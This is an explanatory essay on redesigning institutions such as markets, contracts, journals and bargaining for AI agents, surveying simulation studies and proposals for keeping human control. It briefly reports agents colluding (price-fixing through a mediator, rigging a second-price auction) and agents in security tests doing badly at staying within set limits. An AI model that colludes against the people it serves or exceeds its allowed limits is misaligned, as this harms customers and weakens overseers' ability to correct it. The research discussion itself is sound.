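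Five days after the Axios report, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked governments for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. The first guardrail in his proposal, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit.

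To take a decision back from an AI agent, people need more than the legal right to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep both its authority over a system and physical access to it, yet be unable to switch it off because it has no workable alternative. Whether people could take over in practice depends on spare systems, people who still have the skills, and rehearsals. Suppose a welfare office lets an agent handle its payments and then dismisses its caseworkers. Formally, it has delegated only a task, and the minister can end the arrangement at any time. But if she did, payments would stop the next day because no caseworkers would be left to make them.

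## Redesigning institutions for AI participants

A welfare office could avoid that trap by making sure some caseworkers stay in practice. This adds a safeguard to an existing institution. Some researchers want to go further and build new institutions for a world in which many participants are AI agents.

Redesigning an institution means changing who can take part in it, what they own and owe, or how their choices produce results. In the town short of water, a redesign could give each household a monthly water allowance and let garden controllers trade it by the hour. A keen gardener could then buy water from a neighbour who is away, and the town could drop its permitted watering days. Improving the agents would instead mean building controllers that keep to the permitted days, and patching the old rules might mean raising the fines for households whose controllers don't. The boundaries between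 these approaches are blurry. For example, trading shares in auctions held at intervals could count as a patch or a redesign.

### One kind of participant

*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) makes the broadest case for redesign. Auctions, contracts and companies all developed among people, who can't read each other's minds, learn skills slowly and each remain one person for life. The many institutions in the historical record therefore all had the same kind of participant. A contract with a plumber, for instance, relies on the same person knowing how to mend the pipe, promising to do it, doing it, answering for mistakes and getting paid. With AI, these roles needn't all belong to the same agent, because an owner can copy an agent's skill without copying its promise or its bank account.

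Gurney and Morstatter compare institutions using a checklist that covers rights and duties, who learns what, and how payment works, among other things. Sealed-bid and open auctions, for example, differ on this checklist only in what bidders learn about each other. New institutions can then be sought in the gaps between familiar ones.

The researchers simulated the same work under three sets of rules. Eight customers posted 64 prepaid route-planning tasks. Sixteen providers each had a planning program, and each program had one exact copy.

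| Rules | What the copy is | Who owes the work | Who gets paid | Participants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | A new, independent supplier | The supplier that takes the task | The same supplier | 40 |
| Licensing | Extra capacity that the original provider owns | A temporary worker with no account | The original provider | 24, plus 64 temporary workers |
| Succession | An heir to the provider's commitments but not its money | The provider and its heir jointly | Whichever of them does the work | 40, including 16 heirs |

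All three runs produced the same routes in the same times. But every task succeeded, so the simulation didn't test what happens when somebody fails to deliver. Gurney and Morstatter write that the simulation has no bearing on efficiency, incentives or realism. It shows only that the three sets of rules are clear enough to run on a computer. The licensing rules look risky because they give the duty to a worker with no assets, who would hardly be worth suing.

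They found no complete human equivalent of the succession rules, but their search was limited. They accept that a wider search might keep leading back to familiar institutions, which would suggest that those institutions suit more than people alone.

### Trading without money

AI agents might not need money as people do. The economist Narayana Kocherlakota showed in 1998 that a complete enough record of past dealings can do what money does, and agents can keep such records more easily than people.

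Imas and Krishnan tested whether language-model agents could manage without money. Each agent started with one good and wanted another. A direct swap works only if the owner of the wanted good also wants what the agent has. Among 12 agents with random wants, the chance of that is one in eleven. Small groups managed to trade, but with 8 to 12 agents fewer than half of the trades succeeded. A central planner helped slightly, and letting agents issue IOUs didn't help much either. The agents never began using the IOUs as money, although the models could explain why money would be sensible. When the researchers added an exchange with money, every agent got what it wanted.

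This doesn't prove that agents need money in particular. If exactly one agent wants each good, top trading cycles would also satisfy everyone, without money. The agents needed a good procedure, and somebody had to build it for them.

### Rules for selfish agents

Ng and Shen simulated a market in which agents could take goods and deliver nothing, and their results allow a rough ranking of such procedures. Each figure is honest agents' average total gain over 200 rounds.

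| Rule added to ordinary talk | Total gain |
|---|---|
| A mediator that carries out both sides of a trade | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and choose trading partners | 1,352 |
| A regulator that warns, fines and suspends | 1,288 |
| Nothing | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge, for a fee | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 685 |

Four of the seven additions did worse than talk alone. Contracts did badly because each trade needed a new contract. Agents rejected or ignored many of them, broke 21% of those that fell due, and made about a fifth as many trades as with talk alone. The regulator produced the most equal gains. Ng and Shen ran each rule once with a single model, so small differences in the table mean little.

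Contracts worked much better in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of a model crossed a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. Neither player started with any chips of the other's colour, so they often needed each other's help. When the players could only make promises, they failed to make about a third of the promised chip transfers. When they could first agree on a contract that a program enforced, their combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum, averaged over six models.

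On boards where only one player could finish alone, contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. This is good for fairness, but it gives a strong party little reason to sign a contract.

The form of the contract also affected how often both players finished. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished 61% of the time without a contract and 79% with a contract written as an enforced program. When the contract was in ordinary English and another model interpreted it, both finished 46% of the time. The players seemed to trust the English contract too much and stopped making the extra trades they still needed.

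The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wyse and colleagues' players negotiated once and a program then made the payments, whereas Ng and Shen's agents had to sign again for every trade and could still break their agreements. Both studies suggest that selfish agents do best when a rule makes cheating impossible and takes little effort. Tewolde and colleagues' *CoopEval* (2026) compared four mechanisms across four games and likewise found that contracts and mediators worked best. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that agents colluded less when rules were enforced as they traded than when they were merely told not to collude.

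These results are about coordination, and all but the collusion study measure only the agents' own gains. None of the simulated markets included people. A mediator that guarantees every deal would also guarantee price-fixing deals between sellers.

### An economy with a valve

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose keeping agents' trading partly separate from everyone else's. They describe "sandbox economies", linked markets in which agents trade with each other, and classify them by whether they were designed or grew unplanned, and by how easily problems can cross their boundaries. They expect that, without a change of course, a vast agent economy will emerge that nobody designed and whose boundary lets problems through easily.

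One way to tighten the boundary is to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose agents hold credits worth $10 million and the exchange office converts at most 1% of them a day. If the agents all try to cash out at once, they can withdraw only $100,000 on the first day, which gives people time to find the fault. The limit would protect a shop less if its suppliers' agents had stopped working.

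A separate currency also allows equal budgets. A division passes the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's test of fairness if nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own. Suppose Ann and Ben get 100 credits each and want the same holiday cottage, which is worth 60 credits to Ann and 40 to Ben. If Ann's agent gets it for 50, her cottage and remaining credits are worth 110 to her, so she doesn't envy Ben his 100. They would be worth only 90 to Ben, so he doesn't envy her either. But if Ann's agent misjudges her preferences and pays 75, her share is worth only 85 to her, and she would prefer Ben's. Equal budgets therefore don't make up for differences in the agents' ability, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. The scheme also needs a way to check that each account belongs to a different person, because somebody with five false identities would collect 500 credits.

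They also suggest "mission economies", in which agents earn credits for progress on a public goal such as fighting climate change.

The valve lets people correct problems, at least while the agent economy is small. It gets harder to use as more business passes through it, because closing it does more damage. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a fully sealed economy would be useless and that no single party controls how permeable the boundary is. A company that let its agents trade directly in dollars would avoid the controls and gain an advantage over companies that obeyed them. Brunnermeier's plan for separate trading venues has a similar weakness.

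### Designing a market together with its traders

Most research on trading agents leaves the market's rules alone and tries to build a better trader. Chen and colleagues want researchers to choose the rules as well, taking into account how traders will respond. They write the problem as choosing the rules *θ* to maximise

*J*(*θ*, *π*(*θ*)), subject to *U*ₕ ≥ *L*ₕ for every person *h*.

Here *π*(*θ*) is how people and agents behave once they have adapted to the rules, and *J* measures how well the market meets its goal, such as accurate prices. The condition requires each person's outcome *U*ₕ to be at least a set level *L*ₕ, such as what they get from the existing market.

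Chen and colleagues simulated a market in which traders bet on whether each of up to 60 datasets would come out within 12 days. Ten people had strong agents, ten had weak ones, and ten traded slowly for themselves. A fixed budget paid for gathering news, for a dealer who was always ready to trade, and for checking the results. The market scored points when its prices were more accurate than the initial estimates and lost half a point for each bet it settled wrongly. The researchers wrote down their predictions before running the simulation.

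They first tuned each part of the market for its own goal, which for the exchange was as much trading as possible. Then they tuned all the parts together for the market's score. The average score rose 79%, from 2.62 to 4.69, and the score improved in 37 of 40 simulated worlds.

The gain came from a source they had not expected. As evidence became more useful for settling bets, the benefit of tuning evidence and checking together fell from 3.0 points to −0.3. They had predicted that this benefit would rise, because good evidence would replace some of the checking.

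Batch clearing produced the improvement, and only when slow traders were present. When continuous trading replaced it, the score was 2.53, no better than tuning the parts separately. This one rule change therefore seems to explain practically the whole 79%, and Budish and colleagues had already proposed it for stock exchanges in 2013. The researchers also simply assumed that an exchange tuned on its own would choose continuous trading. The 79% figure is thus better evidence for batch clearing in mixed markets than for designing everything jointly.

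Other results support joint design more directly. Making the dealer ideal added 0.37 points when the researchers did it first and nothing when they did it last, while improving the information added 0.09 points when done first and 0.33 when done last. Someone who improved one part at a time could therefore easily misjudge how much each change helps. Also, when the news gatherer was paid per report, it kept repeating old news, and wrongly settled bets rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per world.

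When Claude models read the news, batch clearing still raised the market's score in all six worlds tested, but slow traders did slightly worse. A market can thus get better at its stated goal while the people in it lose money. Chen and colleagues would keep some protections fixed, including contract terms, limits on losses and the right to dispute a result. They would change other rules only between contracts and on a public schedule. People could then still correct the market, though more slowly than its agents adapt.

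### Törnberg's principles

Törnberg derives seven principles for institutions of AI agents from research on human institutions, including Ostrom's. The main example is science, where agents can write papers much faster than anyone can review them.

| Principle | How a journal for AI researchers might apply it |
|---|---|
| Those who benefit must contribute | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others' papers |
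| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Editors keep their role by deciding well, and authors can appeal |
| Different judgements stay separate | One step checks whether a finding is sound, another how much attention it deserves |
| Judgements are independent | Reviewers use different models and write before seeing each other's views |
| Criticism gets a reward and leads to correction | Replications earn credit, and a paper's standing can change after publication |
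| People set the direction | People choose the research goals, and agents choose the methods |
| The rules change with experience | The journal compares sets of rules and revises its own |

Under the first principle, if every paper needs three reviews, an operator who submits 1,000 papers must supply 3,000 reviews, so reviewing keeps up with writing however fast the agents are. Because the reviews might be careless, Törnberg suggests reviewing them too. If the journal checks one review in ten, then one in ten of those checks, and so on, the total comes to about 3,333 reviews, which is manageable. Operators could still trade favourable reviews.

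Törnberg presents the principles as hypotheses and proposes testing them on matched populations. Researchers would give the same agents the same tasks under two sets of rules, such as compulsory and voluntary reviewing. Because only the rules would differ, researchers could attribute any consistent difference in results to the rules. This is very hard with human societies, whose members and histories differ along with their laws. Researchers would measure what the agents achieve separately from whether they stay within the limits people set, since the agents in OpenAI's July security tests achieved a lot but did badly at staying within limits.

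Törnberg's journal, MoltJournal, already applies five of the principles, but there are no experimental results yet. Any results would apply only to the models tested, so researchers would need to repeat the tests as models change. Of the main proposals here, this one does the most to allow correction, through appeals and through findings and rules that can be revised. Whether such an institution served people would depend on the goals people gave it.

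### Paying the neighbours

Some disputes need regulation today because bargaining would be too much trouble. In 1960 Ronald Coase pointed out that a polluter and its neighbours could reach a private deal if bargaining took no time, effort or money. Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that personal AI agents could make such deals easy enough to replace many rules. Obadia (2026) sets out a similar vision for ARIA, a British research funding agency.

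Suppose each of 20 households on a street wants 10 cents to put up with a delivery van's fumes. Their agents together quote the van's agent $2. If a detour would cost $3, the van's agent pays and the van drives through. If a detour would cost only $1, the van takes it. A ban would force the van to detour even at $3, while with no rule it would drive through even to save $1. In an emergency, the agents could waive the fee.

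Somebody first has to decide whether residents have a right to clean air or the van has a right to use the road. A poor family with an asthmatic child might want $10 to accept the fumes but be able to pay only $1 to stop them. If a detour costs the van $5, it will take the detour when the family holds the right and drive through when it doesn't. Krier accepts that the initial assignment of rights is a political choice, and that poor people may sell their rights cheaply because they need the cash. Courts would still have to enforce the deals, and the state would have to forbid acts that no payment could justify, such as releasing a dangerous virus.

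Easier bargaining also doesn't stop people from exaggerating. Suppose a developer would pay ten neighbours up to $30,000 in total to accept an ugly building. Nine would each accept $1,000 and the tenth wants $5,000, so $14,000 would satisfy everybody. But each neighbour gains by asking for more, and if all ten add $2,000, the total reaches $34,000 and the deal fails. Krier suggests that neighbours state their minimums privately and all receive the same price, so that they wouldn't gain by exaggerating. In this example, though, the lowest price that satisfies everyone is $5,000 each, or $50,000 in total, so the deal fails even when they are honest. The neighbour with the highest minimum can also raise the common price by lying.

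Another of Krier's remedies is a regular charge on the price a person claims. That would discourage exaggeration, but the people who honestly hate the building most would pay the most.

Personal agents look most useful for small, frequent disputes with clear rights. They may also suit copyright, and *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) sketches agents that license creators' work automatically. For questions such as a neighbourhood's character, Krier would give everyone an equal vote whatever their wealth. This keeps people in charge of corrections, but Krier also concedes by proposing it that bargaining alone wouldn't serve them well.

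### If AI solves coordination by itself

Some people in AI safety think that redesigning institutions now is mostly wasted effort. They regard most coordination problems as failures of intelligence and expect systems far more capable than people to solve them. They think the important task over the next few decades is to keep such systems under control or give them the right goals, and that today's institutional problems will then seem outdated.

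AI agents could plausibly reduce problems of search and cost, because better agents will find trading partners, draft contracts and spot loopholes more easily. But some obstacles to trade come from incentives. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value, and neither can be sure that a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary scheme without a subsidy can complete every worthwhile deal. The proof already assumes perfectly rational traders, so the limit would still apply to more capable agents.

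*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a case where even free negotiation fails. The workers one firm lays off are also other firms' customers. Suppose each of ten firms would save 4 by automating, but its layoffs would reduce total sales by 10, spread evenly over all ten. A firm that automates gains 4 and loses only 1 from its own layoffs, so they all automate, and each ends up 6 worse off. They would all benefit from an agreement not to automate, but each does best if the other nine sign and it stays out, which a law could prevent by binding all ten.

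More capable AI might help people write that law, but somebody would still have to pass it. The optimistic view also assumes that people stay in control over the next few decades, which depends partly on the quality of their institutions.

### Certifying agents and keeping the old rules

A more cautious approach is to test and certify agents and leave institutions as they are. Riemer and colleagues' proposal for pricing agents takes this approach. People already know the existing rules, courts have interpreted them, and a regulator can withdraw a certificate much more easily than it can undo a new kind of market.

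Chen and colleagues accept that existing rules should stay wherever certified agents are good enough. They mainly object that an agent's behaviour depends on the market around it. In their simulation, the same agents gained or lost depending on the rules, so a certificate earned in one market may mean little in another. According to Chen and colleagues, the first live agent marketplaces use both approaches, combining tests of agents with rules on registration, trading rates and failed deals.

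Certification seems the better first step when the problem is in an individual agent, such as one that overspends its budget. It helps less when well-behaved agents produce a bad result together. For example, agents loyally serving ten fishing companies might collectively overfish the same waters.

### Who chooses the goal

Small changes to how a redesign's goal is defined can change which design wins. Suppose one market design scores 3 points for accurate prices but settles four bets wrongly, while another scores 2 points and settles one wrongly. Chen and colleagues subtract half a point per error, so the second design wins by 1.5 to 1. If the penalty were 0.2 points, the first would win by 2.2 to 1.8. People who lose money when a bet is settled wrongly would presumably want a higher penalty than the exchange would.

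Törnberg notes that experiments can test whether agents keep to a goal but not whether the goal is legitimate. Törnberg wants people to keep authority over goals and to answer to everyone affected. This is easier to arrange for a journal than for a whole economy. Tomašev and colleagues cite critics of mission-led policy, who say that goals set from the top can favour particular industries. These critics also say that pursuing one aim, such as protecting the environment, can damage another, such as growth in poorer countries.

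### Checking a design that few people can follow

AI can now search millions of possible rules, so the best design may be one that no person would have thought of. In the United Nations University's *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves*, rector Tshilidzi Marwala warns that guarantees about such rules may not last when the participants keep learning.

A correct proof about an auction still holds when AI agents do the bidding, but only if its assumptions are met. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, honest bidding is provably the best plan for each bidder acting alone, however clever the others are. The proof doesn't cover bidders who cooperate. If the only two bidders value a painting at $100 and $90 and bid honestly, the seller gets $90. But if their agents cooperate, the lower bidder's agent can bid nothing, and the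 seller gets nothing.

A computer can therefore verify a design's proof while people concentrate on whether its assumptions fit the participants. Judging that fit is hardest for designs that have no proof and have only passed tests in simulation. Marwala would require a stress test before any national market mechanism starts and would name a regulator with the power to withdraw the mechanism.

### Whether redesign can come in time

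Redesigns that need the fewest people to agree will probably come first. A journal can change its reviewing rules, and a shopping platform can add a mediator, without a new law. Charging vans for fumes would require legislators to define a new right, and a partly sealed agent economy would need many companies and countries to keep to the same boundary.

Agents' own infrastructure is growing without much design. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) checked the online community around OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, for 64 functions that a sociological theory says a society needs, and found at most 19% of them. The developers had built many technical tools but almost nothing for governing the agents. Ruan's foundation has an interest in the subject, and a different theory would give a different count. Still, Ruan's argument that governance should be designed before habits settle fits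 Collingridge's point that new technologies are easier to change early on.

Acting early is also risky because some redesigns are hard to undo. New York limited the number of its taxi permits and let owners trade them, and around 2014 they sold for more than $1 million each. Owners then had a strong reason to fight any change that would lower the price. If a town gives households tradeable water rights and the scheme goes wrong, the town may have to buy the rights back. A trial on a few streets for one summer, with allowances that expire in the autumn, would avoid this problem.
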